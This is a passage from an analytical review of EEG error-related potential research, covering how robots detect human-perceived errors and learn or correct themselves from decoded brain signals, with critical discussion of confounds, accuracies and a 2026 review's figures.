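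The same Freiburg group found that deep convolutional networks, which learn their own features from nearly raw EEG, significantly improved the decoding of robot errors. *The role of robot design in decoding error-related information from EEG signals* (Behncke, Schirrmeister and colleagues, 2018) then applied such a network to the ball task, apparently using the same recordings from 12 people. The median accuracy was 65 per cent for NAO and 64 per cent for the other robot, about 11 points above the earlier result. The two analyses divided the data differently, however, so they are not strictly comparable.

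The difference between the robots was not significant, and Behncke and colleagues conclude that error decoding should work with various robot designs. With 12 people and two robots, they could easily have missed a modest effect of design. Their other result seems more informative. Using EEG from the whole video, the network identified which of the two robots a person was watching with 78 per cent accuracy, which was better than it did at identifying failures. Some of the useful signal came from the back of the head, over the visual areas of the brain. A decoder will use any visible difference between two sets of videos, so a high score alone doesn't show that it has detected a reaction to an error.

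### A robot that looks the wrong way

In *A neuro-based method for detecting context-dependent erroneous robot action*, Ehrlich and Cheng wanted a measure of inappropriate robot behaviour that would be less prone to bias than questionnaires. Thirteen people sat facing a NAO robot. A white square appeared to the left or right of its head or above it, and the person pressed the matching arrow key as quickly as possible. NAO then turned its head towards the square or, on about a third of the trials, in one of the two other directions. A left turn was correct on some trials and wrong on others, depending on where the square was, so the movement alone didn't show whether NAO had made an error. Because the person had just pressed a key, they also had a definite expectation of what NAO would do.

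With 12 usable participants, a linear classifier was right on 69.7 per cent of trials, ranging from 55 to 83 per cent across participants. A classifier that never reported an error would have scored about 67 per cent, so the separate rates for errors and correct turns are more useful. The classifier detected 60.5 per cent of the errors and correctly identified 74.7 per cent of the correct turns, which gives a balanced accuracy of 68 per cent, where chance is 50. One detection multiplies the odds of an error by 2.4, well below the factor of eight in the door example.

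*A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials* (Ehrlich and Cheng, 2018) compared the head turns with a version of the task in which an on-screen cursor moved towards or away from the square. The rules, timing and error rates were the same in both versions. The paper seems to draw on the same 13 people, this time keeping 11, so it is not an independent replication. Accuracy was 90.6 per cent for the cursor and 69.0 per cent for the robot, and it was lower with the robot for every participant. The chance threshold, adjusted for the number of trials, was 53.6 per cent.

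The responses to the cursor and the robot had much the same shape, with a correlation of 0.70 between their difference waves across electrodes and time, but the robot's was weaker. At an electrode on the top of the head, whether a trial was an error or correct explained at most 14 per cent of the variation in voltage for the cursor and 4 per cent for the robot. Ehrlich and Cheng suspect that a turning head is harder to take in than a sliding square. Presumably people were no less sure that NAO would follow their key press than that the cursor would. If so, the strength of the signal depends heavily on what the error looks like, and a weak response is poor evidence that someone's expectation was weak.

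The decoders also transferred badly. One trained on the cursor and tested on the robot caught only 35 per cent of the errors, because it classified most actions as correct. Its overall accuracy was still 68.3 per cent, similar to that of a decoder trained on the robot itself.

Some of the decoder's success could come from coloured feedback in the display. A frame appeared around the square 330 milliseconds after the head or cursor began to move, green for a correct response and red for an error, and the decoder used data from up to 600 milliseconds. The colours cannot explain all of its success, because the largest difference in the averaged waveforms came at about 260 milliseconds, before the frame appeared. They also cannot explain the gap between cursor and robot, since both versions had them.

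### Errors that people feel

*Detection of tactile-based error-related potentials (ErrPs) in human-robot interaction* (Kim and Kirchner, 2023) tested errors that people felt rather than saw. Eight students wore an orthosis, a motorised brace, on the right arm while they bent and straightened it. On 6 of every 32 movements, the orthosis pushed the other way for a quarter of a second. The students pressed a button in their left hand whenever they felt this happen, and they reported 471 of the 480 errors.

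The decoder combined a filter that enhances the error response with a support vector machine. Its balanced accuracy was 97.5 per cent, where chance is 50, and no participant's score was below 93. It detected 96 per cent of the errors and misclassified fewer than one in a hundred correct movements as errors, so one detection would multiply the odds that the robot had made an error by about 120.

The button press may have helped the decoder. People pressed the button about 0.75 seconds after the error on average, and the decoder used a full second of data, which therefore included brain activity from the press. Kim and Kirchner ran two small checks, each on one person. A participant who came back on another day and pressed nothing produced an equally good result, 99.1 per cent compared with 98.7. For a second participant, they trained the decoder on sessions with immediate presses and tested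 it on others. Without any presses, it still detected every error, but its false alarm rate rose to 17 per cent. When he deliberately waited before pressing, for about 4.5 seconds on average, it detected only 53 per cent of errors. Good decoding probably doesn't require a button press, but a decoder trained on people who press one may come to depend on it.

A second worry, harder to dismiss, is that part of the 97.5 per cent may come from detecting a jolt, whatever the person expected. Every error came with a sudden push against the arm, and the correct movements involved nothing similar. Someone who knew the push was coming would still feel it, and it would presumably still affect the EEG. The experiment had no condition with announced pushes, so the size of this contribution is unknown.

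### Judging a robot surgeon

*Evaluating robotic actions* (Lingelbach, Rips and colleagues, 2025) moved closer to a practical application, in which people train surgical robots by watching them. Sixteen volunteers without surgical experience each watched 1,000 clips of a robot arm pressing a rod, used in place of a scalpel, onto the organs of a model torso. Small lights marked where to cut and went out if the robot pressed there hard enough. In 35% of the clips, the robot missed or pressed too lightly. The participants silently judged each attempt.

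The best decoder had an area under the ROC curve of 0.67, compared with 0.51 for a classifier that guessed. It used the period from 1.35 to 2 seconds after the clip began, while decoders using earlier periods scored 0.60 and 0.58. The clips lasted 1.5 seconds, so most of the useful signal came when the clip was over or nearly over. Lingelbach and colleagues found slower differences that lasted almost to the end of the recording, rather than the typical responses to observed errors. They interpret these differences as continuing attention and evaluation. Participants had to check the position, length and pressure of each cut, so they could be sure an attempt was good only once it was complete.

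A signal this late could still help train a robot, as Lingelbach and colleagues point out, but it may come too late to stop a bad cut. It is also less direct evidence about a person's mental model, because someone can conclude that a cut was poor without having expected a good one. The lights again complicate the interpretation, because they stayed on after a failure and went out after a success.

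### Who decides which trials were errors

In all these experiments the researchers planned the errors, and in most of them they labeled the trials by the plan alone. Lingelbach and colleagues did not ask their 16 participants to judge each clip, but they had some support for their labels because nine people in a preliminary study had classified the clips accurately. Kim and Kirchner also used the planned labels, but they dropped every trial on which the participant's button press disagreed, which left only errors that the person had noticed.

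*Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* used only participants' reports to decide which trials counted as errors. Twelve people watched an agent move through a maze on a screen (there was no physical robot). An arrow showed which way the agent should turn, and participants pressed a button whenever they thought it had gone the other way. Some trials added a tone or a vibration that matched or contradicted the agent's move.

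A small convolutional network, using one electrode over the front and centre of the head, classified 82 per cent of trials correctly with the arrow alone and 91 per cent when a matching tone and vibration accompanied it. The paper mentions only a minor imbalance between the two classes, so chance was near 50 per cent. Contradictory signals lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 6 percentage points, depending on the combination. A cheerful tone after a wrong turn may leave people less certain of what they saw, or at least make the moment of recognition vary more.

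These labels record the participants' own judgements, which is an advantage, but the way they were collected weakens the comparison. For errors, the analysed stretch of EEG was centred on the button press. Correct moves involved no press, so the stretch was centred on the agent's arrival at the junction. The decoder was therefore comparing EEG from a person pressing a button with EEG from a person watching a screen, at different points in the trial. The paper argues that the activity was strongest over the front and centre of the head, as expected of an ErrP, and showed no clear sign of a hand movement.

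*Inferring individual evaluation criteria for reaching trajectories with obstacle avoidance from EEG* uses participants' own judgements where there is no agreed right answer. Seventeen people operated a robot arm that moved back and forth past a wine glass, and released a joystick whenever they thought the arm would hit it. The arm then rose and passed over the glass. People differ on how close is too close, so a label fixed in advance would have been wrong for some of them. Because releasing the joystick is a movement that could itself affect the EEG, the researchers checked for that effect separately.

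A question after each trial would provide the same kind of label without adding a movement to the recording. Welke and colleagues asked "Action correct?" after every video, switching the yes and no keys every 40 trials, but they used the answers only to check that people were paying attention. Those answers would have shown only whether people thought the action was correct. None of these studies asked participants on each trial what they had expected the robot to do.

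| Study and task | People analysed | Errors (% of trials) | Decoder | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welke and colleagues, pouring | 5 | 40–50 | Power in frequency bands, linear classifier | 62% | 50% |
| Welke and colleagues, lifting a ball | 11 | 50 | The same | 53% | 50% |
| Behncke and colleagues, lifting a ball | 12 | 50 | Deep convolutional network | 64–65% | 50% |
| Ehrlich and Cheng, robot's head | 11 | About 35 | Average voltages, linear classifier | 68% (balanced) | 50% |
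| Ehrlich and Cheng, cursor | 11 | About 35 | The same | 90% (balanced) | 50% |
| Kim and Kirchner, orthosis | 8 | 19 | Spatial filter, support vector machine | 97.5% (balanced) | 50% |
| Lingelbach and colleagues, surgery clips | 16 | 35 | Spatial filter, linear classifier | 0.67 (area under curve) | 0.51 |
| *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback*, maze | 12 | Near 50 | Small convolutional network | 82–91% | Near 50% |

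### Rare events

Robots in these experiments usually act correctly. In most of the studies Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, programmed errors made up 20 to 35 per cent of trials. The results are hard to interpret mainly because these errors are rare, and rare events evoke a P300 even when nobody has made a mistake. *Real-Time Mobile Robot Obstacles Detection and Avoidance Through EEG Signals* describes the ErrP as a response to "an unexpected, randomly presented sensory stimulus", a description that also fits the response to an occasional odd tone in a series of identical ones.

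A standard measure of surprise based only on an event's frequency is −log₂ p, where p is the event's probability. If a robot errs on 20 per cent of trials, each error carries 2.3 bits of surprise and each correct action 0.3. If it errs on half the trials, both carry one bit. A brain response that depended only on frequency would therefore distinguish errors from correct actions at a 20 per cent error rate but not at 50 per cent.

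The rarity of errors is a confound even though the aim is to detect surprise. Someone who has seen a robot succeed four times out of five expects it to succeed, but that expectation is little more than a running count, which people also keep for things like flickering lamps. The robot could learn nothing about the person's other beliefs from a response to rarity. Several designs could test whether a response reflects rarity or a richer mental model.

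| Design | If the response depends on rarity | If the response depends on error |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and correct actions equally common | No difference between them | Errors stand out |
| The same task at two error rates | The difference shrinks as errors become common | The difference stays the same |
| Some correct actions made rare | Rare correct actions look like errors | Rare correct actions look like other correct ones |
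| Errors more common than correct actions | Correct actions stand out | Errors stand out |

The Freiburg experiments used the first design, or came close to it. Their decoders still did better than chance, so rarity cannot be the whole explanation, although the visible differences between the videos remain a possible one. The loss of rarity may have caused the low accuracies, but so may the lack of a precise moment of error, which a decoder needs to line up its trials.

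Ehrlich and Cheng collected the data for the second design. They used error rates of 20 per cent in half of the blocks and 50 per cent in the other half, to stop people getting used to one rate, but pooled the blocks for the analysis. Decoding the blocks separately would show whether the response to NAO's wrong turns weakens when wrong turns are as common as right ones, and it would need no new participants. Ehrlich and Cheng balanced the two classes when training the decoder, and Lingelbach and colleagues also equalised the number of trials. This stops the decoder from being biased towards the more common class, but the participants still saw a robot that was mostly right.

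None of the decoding experiments described here included rare correct actions as a separate condition, or a robot that was usually wrong. Even these designs would not isolate the effect of a person's mental model. To do that, researchers would have to change what people believe about the robot and keep everything else the same. They could tell one group that a robot arm can distinguish a bearing from a shaft, tell another group that it cannot, and show both the same sequence of actions. Errors would then be equally rare and look identical for both groups, so any difference in their responses would have to come from their beliefs. Such an experiment would directly test the suggestion in *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of trust in automated agents, that error signals could serve as an early sign of a mismatch between a person's mental model and a machine.

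*Coordinating With a Robot Partner Affects Neural Processing Related to Action Monitoring* (Czeszumski, Gert and colleagues, 2021) compares people's brain responses when they work with a human and with a robot. Participants held one end of a frame with a tablet on it and tilted the frame to guide a virtual ball around a circular track, while another person or a two-armed robot held the other end. The program knocked the ball off course every four seconds on average. EEG recordings of 12 people showed a stronger response to these disturbances, over the front and centre of the head, when the partner was the robot.

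The disturbances came at the same average rate with both partners, so rarity cannot explain the difference. Beliefs about the partner might explain it, but so might differences in play. The ball moved faster and strayed further from the track when two people played, although Czeszumski and colleagues tried to account for such differences in their analysis. The program, rather than either partner, caused the disturbances. The researchers did not try to decode single events.

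### Workload, boredom and silence

In the studies so far, volunteers had little to do besides pay attention to the robot. People at work have other things on their minds, and two studies in the review by Achanccaray and colleagues suggest that this weakens the signal. In *Prediction of cognitive conflict during unexpected robot behavior under different mental workload* (John et al., 2024), participants moved the end of a robot arm to play a game while doing mental arithmetic. The arm stopped unexpectedly on a third of the trials. High workload made the ErrP smaller, which Achanccaray and colleagues interpret as a sign that people were less aware of the error.

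Boredom seems to have a similar effect. In *Characteristics of error-related potentials during large-scale maze exploration by humans and robots*, Fuji and Natsume (2024) studied people exploring a large simulated maze with a robot. The robot consulted them at junctions, and in a related report that the review covers, it went the wrong way on 30 per cent of trials. In the second half of the task some participants became bored, and the ErrP shrank. Boredom is a plausible cause, but by then participants had also seen many errors and had good reason to expect more. A smaller response late in a session could mean that someone has stopped paying attention or has corrected their mental model.

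Both effects matter for a robot that treats the absence of a signal as agreement. The decoder for NAO's head turns caught 66 per cent of errors and raised false alarms on 29 per cent of correct turns. If the robot surprises its user with one action in five, the chance that she was surprised falls from 20 per cent to 11 when the decoder detects no error. If a heavy workload cut the hit rate to 45 per cent (an invented figure) and left the false alarm rate unchanged, the chance would fall only to 16 per cent, and the robot would learn very little from the absence of a signal.

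The calculation also leaves out the errors she never notices, which even a perfect decoder would miss because they produce no response to detect. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* describes how people who supervise highly reliable automation often become worse at detecting its errors and at taking over. In an hour-long experiment with an error every few trials, the rarity of errors probably strengthens the response, but over months beside a robot that almost never fails, it may leave the person too inattentive to respond at all. A hit rate measured in a short calibration session could therefore greatly overstate how often the robot would detect an error in daily use.

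## Experiments in which brain signals teach or correct a robot

A robot can use a decoded ErrP to correct its current action or to adapt how it chooses later ones. Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014) make this distinction in *Errare machinale est*, and Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues point out that fewer researchers have worked on learning than on correction. Correction requires a more accurate decoder because each decision depends on a single detection. A robot that learns can combine many detections, so it can improve even if a fair number of them are wrong.

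### Changing course in mid-reach

In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (2017), Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues had people watch a Baxter robot choose between two objects. A light briefly showed the person which object was correct. Baxter then chose at random, with a 70 per cent chance of being right, and moved its arm sideways to show its choice. As the arm lifted, it released a switch, which marked the start of the recording window. The system collected 800 milliseconds of EEG and took another 10 to 30 milliseconds to classify it. If the system found an ErrP, Baxter switched to the other object and the face on its screen changed from neutral to embarrassed. Otherwise the arm kept going.

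Five people took part in the live sessions, but the analysis excludes one who was meditating. The researchers trained the decoder on each person's first 50 trials. They report live performance only as a graph of the area under the ROC curve, and say it was lower than when they decoded the recordings afterwards. That offline decoding gave an area of 0.65 and an accuracy of 64 per cent, where chance was 56 per cent.

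The decoder is not accurate enough for this task. With only two objects, Baxter ends up at the correct one exactly when the decoder is right, so its success rate after correction equals the decoder's accuracy, which is lower than the 70 per cent Baxter would have achieved without correction. A lower success rate might still be acceptable where a missed error could injure someone, and Salazar-Gomez and colleagues set the decoder's threshold to avoid misses more than false alarms. But the more often a robot already chooses correctly, the more accurate the decoder has to be before the robot should change course on one signal.

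When Baxter acted on a wrong classification, the person saw it make another mistake, which produced a second ErrP with about twice the amplitude of the first. The researchers decoded this second ErrP offline with 74 per cent accuracy overall, and 87 per cent in trials where Baxter had started towards the correct object. They attribute the stronger response to the participants' knowledge that the robot was supposed to obey them. If they are right, the second ErrP is better evidence about a mental model than the first, because it depends on a belief about how this particular robot works.

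The decoder may simply have picked up the brain's response to a visible change in the robot, whatever the person expected. When Baxter wrongly abandoned the correct object, its arm changed direction and its face turned embarrassed, and neither happened when it rightly kept going. Accuracy was lower, at 74 per cent, when the analysis also included trials that began with a wrong choice, in which changing direction was correct.

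Baxter did not act on the second ErrP in these sessions. By the same calculation as before, acting on it would have brought the arm to the correct object about 74 per cent of the time, slightly more often than ignoring the signal.

When a robot has more than two options, an ErrP is less useful because it doesn't show which other option the person wanted. The group's next system used muscle signals to get this information. In *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals* (DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues, 2018), Baxter moved a power drill to one of three targets on a mock aircraft fuselage, again with a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly. If the decoder found an ErrP, the robot stopped, lit a lamp at its current target and waited. The person then flexed or extended the right hand, electrodes on the forearm picked up the movement, and the light moved one target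 to the left or right. After 3.5 seconds without a gesture, the robot went to the lit target. People could also interrupt with a gesture at any time, in case the decoder missed an error.

Seven people used this system without calibration, because the researchers had trained the EEG decoder on three others. According to Achanccaray and colleagues, the drill ended up at the correct target 97.3 per cent of the time, while ErrP detection averaged about 54 per cent in a test with only two participants. The gestures therefore account for most of the rise from 70 to 97 per cent. They are deliberate instructions that indicated which target the person had in mind, which the brain signal could not do.

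### Teaching a device where to go

Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, showed that a device can learn a lot from a mediocre decoder. They wanted a neuroprosthesis, such as a robotic arm for a paralysed person, to learn its movements from the user's reactions instead of being steered. Twelve able-bodied volunteers tested this with a cursor that had nine positions, a simulated arm with 13, and a real arm, two metres away, that pointed at 13 positions on a transparent panel. Only the person was told the target position. After each move, the device received a reward of −1 if the decoder found an ErrP and +1 otherwise.

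The device learned by Q-learning. Each move changes Q(s, a), the estimated value of action a in position s, as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.1 × [r + 0.4 × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new position, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action from there. The factor of 0.1 limits how far any one reward, right or wrong, can shift the estimate. Average decoder accuracy ranged from 72.5 to 74.3 per cent across the three experiments. If a decoder is right 74 per cent of the time on both good and bad moves, a good move earns an average reward of 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48 and a bad move earns −0.48. With enough repetitions, the device will learn to favour the good move despite the decoder's errors.

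In runs of 100 moves, the devices reached the target 12 or 13 times on average, compared with about two times for random movement. Both arms did about as well with targets that people had not seen during calibration. By the end, the cursor needed about 1.2 times the smallest possible number of moves, and the arms needed about double that smallest number. Eye movements probably do not explain the decoding, because the same decoders could not tell one direction of movement from another.

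These runs also help distinguish a brain response to errors from a response to rare events. In each run, the device moved at random at first and made many errors, then made fewer as it learned. Decoding accuracy stayed about the same throughout. If the brain were responding only to rare events, the response should have been hard to decode at the start, when errors were common.

However, a wrong move can hardly violate the predictions of someone watching a device move at random. The decoder was probably detecting that a move was bad for the person's goal, as with the person at the door who expects the robot to go through but wants it to stay out. That is the right signal for a prosthesis, but it means the arm learned where people wanted it to go rather than what they thought it would do.

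Less accurate decoders may be enough for simple tasks. Achanccaray and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Schiatti and colleagues in which a robot arm learned a route to a target in around nine iterations, with an accuracy of about 60 per cent in detecting error-related potentials (ErrPs).

### Learning what a gesture means

In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017), a person made a hand gesture and a robot arm responded by moving left, right or forward. Over many trials, the arm had to learn which move went with which gesture. The decoded ErrP was its only reward, so this was not reward shaping.

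On each trial, an infrared sensor turned the gesture into four numbers, three for the direction of the palm and one for how far the hand was closed. The robot received these numbers without a label. Its learning algorithm was a contextual bandit, which chooses one action based on the current situation (the context, here the gesture) and learns only from the reward for that action. For each possible move, the algorithm estimated the reward, added a bonus if it had rarely tried that move in a similar context, and chose the move with the highest total.

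Once the arm started to move, the decoder examined two overlapping stretches of EEG, each 0.7 seconds long. The reward was 0 if it found an ErrP in either stretch and 1 if it found none. Checking both stretches made a reward of 1 more reliable but also caused more false alarms.

Robots make fewer errors as they learn, which leaves few examples for training a decoder. Kim and colleagues therefore trained their decoder while people only watched the arm respond to commands on a screen. The arm responded wrongly in 10 of every 90 trials. They then used the same decoder while those people were gesturing. Seven people worked with a simulated arm and made gestures prompted on the screen. Seven people, including two from the first group, worked with a real arm and chose their gestures freely, so a move was correct only if it matched what they had meant.

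Balanced accuracy averaged 91 per cent with the simulated arm and 90 per cent with the real one. The simulated arm moved correctly on 89 per cent of trials and the real arm on 92 per cent, though in both cases the researchers had first given the algorithm three examples of each gesture with perfect feedback. One person also tried the simulated arm without these examples, and the algorithm still learned.

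The real arm made only 34 wrong moves, between four and seven per person, so its 90 per cent figure is based on very few errors. The decoder caught every wrong move for five people and about half for the other two, 28 in total.

To see what a decoder's mistake does to the robot's learning, suppose that a person keeps making the "left" gesture, that the sensor always reads it in the same way, and that the robot has had no head start. In this simplified case, the algorithm's score for a move is

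score = k / (n + 1) + 2 / √(n + 1)

where n is the number of times the robot has answered this gesture with that move and k is the total reward it has received for doing so. All three moves start with a score of 2. In the example below, the robot begins by moving right and the decoder misses the ErrP.

| Trial | Robot's move | Decoder's output | Reward | Left | Right | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
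| 1 | Right (wrong) | No ErrP (a miss) | 1 | 2.00 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| 2 | Left (correct) | No ErrP | 1 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| 3 | Forward (wrong) | ErrP | 0 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.41 |
| 4 | Right (wrong) | ErrP | 0 | 1.91 | 1.49 | 1.41 |
| 5 | Left (correct) | No ErrP | 1 | 1.82 | 1.49 | 1.41 |

After the third trial, left and right are tied, and in this example the robot chooses right. If the decoder had detected the first error, right would have scored 1.41 and the robot would have gone left. Because of the missed detection, the robot had an even chance of making one extra wrong move, after which a single correct detection is enough to make it favor left.

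A false alarm this early would do at least as much harm, because the correct move would lose its only reward. False alarms matter much less later on. Once the robot has earned ten rewards for moving left, a false alarm on the eleventh trial leaves the estimated reward (the first part of the score) at 0.83 instead of 0.92, whereas a miss on a wrong move the robot has never tried raises that move's estimate from 0 to 0.5. This fits Kim and colleagues' findings. With the real arm, robots made more mistakes when the decoder missed more errors (a correlation of −0.90 between hit rate and mistakes), although the two people with low hit rates account for most of this correlation. False alarms had little effect by themselves.

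Kim, Kirchner and colleagues followed this up in *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* (2020), analysing sessions in which eight people introduced a fourth gesture, "upward", after about 30 trials. A detected ErrP now gave the robot a reward of −0.25 instead of 0. With a few examples beforehand, the robot moved wrongly on 13 per cent of trials, and the small rise in errors after the new gesture was not significant. Without examples, it moved wrongly on 32 per cent of trials, mostly because of early mistakes. No one changed the meaning of a gesture the robot had already learned, so the experiment does not show how quickly it would unlearn an old meaning.

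The decoder missed 37 per cent of errors in the sessions without examples and 29 per cent in the sessions with them. This could be because the brain responds more weakly to errors when they are more frequent, or because participants were tired, since they all did the sessions with examples first.

The follow-up also exposed a kind of mistake that a perfect decoder would not prevent. The sensor misread the gesture on about 6 per cent of trials. Suppose a person gestures left, but the sensor registers a right gesture and the robot moves right, as it has learned to do. The person is surprised, and the decoder correctly detects an ErrP. The robot then wrongly learns that moving right is the incorrect response to a right gesture, because it has no way to represent the possibility that the sensor misread the gesture.

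### A guessing game in which both sides adapt

In the experiments so far, the person has a fixed idea of what is correct and the robot has to discover it. In *Human-agent co-adaptation using error-related potentials*, Ehrlich and Cheng (2018) designed a game with no correct behaviour, in which the person and the robot could each adjust to the other. A NAO robot secretly chose one of three objects: a metal Buddha head, a circuit board or a brain keychain. Every 0.4 seconds, it either shifted its gaze to an object or the person, or kept it where it was. The person watched for as long as they liked, then pressed a key to guess the object. NAO turned to face them, and half a second later one of three lights on its forehead revealed its choice. The decoder classified the EEG from the first second after the light came on.

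This arrangement ties the signal closely to the person's prediction. The left-hand light confirms the guess of someone who chose the left-hand object and contradicts any other guess. The light looks the same either way, so the decoder cannot succeed by detecting a visible difference between errors and correct actions, as it might have with the spilled juice and the dropped balls. The person can also be wrong about only one thing, the robot's choice of object. Because that choice is known to the robot, a match identifies the person's prediction exactly, while a mismatch leaves two possibilities.

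A mismatch means that the person has lost the game as well as predicted wrongly, so they may be disappointed rather than surprised. In the first few games, when people could only guess and lost two times out of three, losing can hardly have surprised them. The difference doesn't matter for the robot's purposes, because in both cases the person couldn't tell from its gaze which object it chose.

NAO's gaze behaviour consisted of 16 probabilities, one for each step between four places: the chosen object, the two other objects and the person. At the start of a run they were all 0.25, so the gaze gave nothing away. After every game the robot updated them by the rule

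new p(i | j) = old p(i | j) + 0.1 × R × n(i, j)

where p(i | j) is the probability of looking at i next when looking at j, and n(i, j) is the number of times it did so in that game. R is +1 if the decoder found no ErrP and −1 if it did. The robot then cut off any value below 0 or above 1 and rescaled the probabilities for each starting place so that they added up to one.

Suppose that during a game NAO looked from the person to the chosen object three times, and never from the person to anything else. If the guess was right and the decoder agreed, the probability of that gaze shift would rise from 0.25 to 0.55, which rescaling would reduce to 0.42. If the decoder wrongly reported an ErrP, the probability would drop to zero, and under the published rule the robot would not make that shift again during the run. Updates this large let the robot learn within a few games, but a single false alarm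 can severely disrupt that learning. Ehrlich and Cheng suspect that this is one reason some runs improved and then got worse.

Each participant first played 150 games to calibrate the decoder. In these games, NAO looked at the chosen object 85 per cent of the time, and people guessed it more than 95 per cent of the time. The robot then announced a false answer in 30 per cent of games to produce enough mismatches. Four runs of 50 games followed, and the robot's gaze was random at the start of each run. The analysis excluded five of the 18 participants, two because of technical problems and three because their decoders did no better than chance.

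For the remaining 13, the decoder was right 81.8 per cent of the time on average. In the three runs with key presses, it caught 70 to 75 per cent of mismatches and raised false alarms on 10 to 18 per cent of matches. One detection therefore multiplied the odds of a mismatch by four to eight, which is close to the figure for the good decoder in the door example.

The median share of correct guesses started at about a third and reached 90, 70 and 80 per cent in the three runs. People also needed 15 to 27 per cent fewer gaze shifts before they guessed. The game was less reliable than the medians suggest. Ehrlich and Cheng count a run as successful if the person guessed at least seven out of ten correctly in three successive blocks of ten games. Ten of the 13 people managed this at least once, but only 16 of the 39 runs were successful.

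#### Who did the learning?

The robot must have contributed to the improvement, because nobody could have done better than chance, one in three, while its gaze was random. But this doesn't show that the ErrPs guided it to a good behaviour. Almost any change to the 16 probabilities makes the gaze depend on the chosen object in some way, and a person who sees the answer after every game could learn to interpret that gaze. For example, people could easily learn to read a robot that always looked away from its chosen object. In principle, then, random rewards could have produced some improvement, with the person doing most of the learning. Giving some participants a robot that learns from sham rewards would test this, but Ehrlich and Cheng describe no such condition.

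They do have some indirect evidence. Guessing was better in runs where the decoder was more accurate, with correlations of 0.71, 0.79 and 0.47 (the last not significant). But good guessing could also have made the decoder look more accurate, because it recognised matches better than mismatches. With the rates from the first run, its accuracy would rise from 79 to 84 per cent as correct guesses went from a third to four fifths, even if the decoder stayed the same.

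The three people whose decoders had failed were nearly a sham group, and they showed no notable improvement, which suggests that useful rewards were necessary. But three people is a small sample, and Ehrlich and Cheng think one of them may not have been concentrating, which would have hurt both the guessing and the decoding.

NAO's learning was erased between runs but the participants' was not, so if people had been gradually learning to read the robot, they should have guessed better in later runs. Their overall guessing did not differ significantly between runs. However, most participants passed seven correct guesses out of ten sooner in the last run, in the second block of ten games instead of the fourth, so they may have learned a little.

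The robot's final behaviour seems more telling. Most successful runs led to either "fixation", in which NAO stared at the chosen object, or "nodding", in which it looked back and forth between the object and the person. Ehrlich and Cheng see nodding as a sign of mutual adaptation, because it had not occurred during calibration and people must have come to find it useful. They also concede that in both behaviours NAO looks at the chosen object more than at the others. Someone who had learned during calibration to pick the object that got the most attention could understand either behaviour immediately. If people had been learning arbitrary codes, some runs should also have ended with NAO avoiding its chosen object or consistently looking at the wrong one, but the researchers saw neither.

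Most likely, people began the runs believing that the robot looks at what it has chosen, partly because 150 calibration games had taught them this, and the robot's gaze then changed to match that belief. If so, most of the gain came from the robot, but the experiment cannot show exactly how much. Showing newcomers recordings of the final gaze patterns would help to estimate this. If they guessed as well as the original partners, the information would be in the robot's behaviour, and any shortfall would measure what the partners had learned. In 2019, Ehrlich and Cheng followed up with a computational model of how the person decides and learns in such a game.

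In their account of the game, the person holds a belief about the robot's gaze policy, and the aim is for the belief and the policy to converge. However, the robot does not estimate that belief. It has only its own 16 probabilities, from which a researcher can work out afterwards what the person must have been assuming.

A robot that knows which key the person pressed can compare it with the chosen object, so it doesn't need EEG. Ehrlich and Cheng used the key presses only to check results, and they left them out of the third of the four runs, in which people watched 15 gaze steps and guessed silently. NAO's gaze settled into fixation with two people and nodding with one, but the researchers draw no firm conclusion because they had no record of what anyone had guessed. A brain signal would be most useful when there are no key presses, but this condition also has the least evidence.

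### The 2026 review and the original figures

Achanccaray and colleagues searched four databases in October 2025 for experiments in which ErrPs could improve human-robot collaboration. They included 13 and excluded papers that only developed decoders. The errors were programmed in seven of the studies and arose naturally in the other six, for instance while a robot was learning. The main result they report is the range of average accuracies already mentioned, 54 to 87.2 per cent. The table compares the review's figures with those in the original papers for the experiments described above that involved live learning or correction, except the drilling task.

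| Experiment | Accuracy in the review (%) | Accuracy in the original paper (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich and Cheng, guessing game | 81.8 | 81.8, without the three people whose decoders failed |
| Kim and colleagues (2017), gestures | None given | 91 simulated, 90 real (both balanced) |
| Kim and colleagues (2020), added gesture | 87.2 | 87.2 with examples beforehand, 76.9 without |
| Iturrate and colleagues, reaching | Not included | 72.5–74.3 |
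| Salazar-Gomez and colleagues, two objects | Not included | 64 (offline) |

The low end of the review's range, 54 per cent, comes from only two participants, those in the drilling task. The high end, 87.2 per cent, is the plain accuracy in the better of two conditions, from sessions in which the robot moved wrongly on only 12.6 per cent of trials. A decoder that never reported an error would have scored 87.4 per cent. The hit and false-alarm rates in the original paper give a balanced accuracy of about 80 per cent, so the decoder was useful, but the review's figure does not show this. The range also omits the higher results from 2017, although that study is among the 13. Ehrlich and Cheng cite a live accuracy of around 65 per cent for the Baxter experiment, but this seems to be the offline figure.

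Achanccaray and colleagues also report correlations of about 0.9 between how well the robot learned and how well the decoder detected ErrPs. These numbers match the 2020 gesture study's correlations between the robot's wrong moves and the number of trials the decoder classified correctly. The decoder can only score a hit when the robot makes a mistake, so more mistakes almost automatically produce more hits. The correlation between wrong moves and the share of errors the decoder missed was 0.71 when the robot started from scratch and a non-significant 0.21 when it had seen examples.

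According to the review, the robot in the guessing game updated its behaviour after wrong guesses, but it did so after every game. The summary table attributes all of the improvement in guessing to the ErrP, which the experiment could not establish because it had no sham condition.

Achanccaray and colleagues raise the concern that participants in one of the 13 laboratory studies, an assembly task with simulated emergencies, had never worked with a robot. Experienced operators may well respond differently, since they have had much longer to learn what their robot normally does.

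## Simulated robots trained on decoded brain signals

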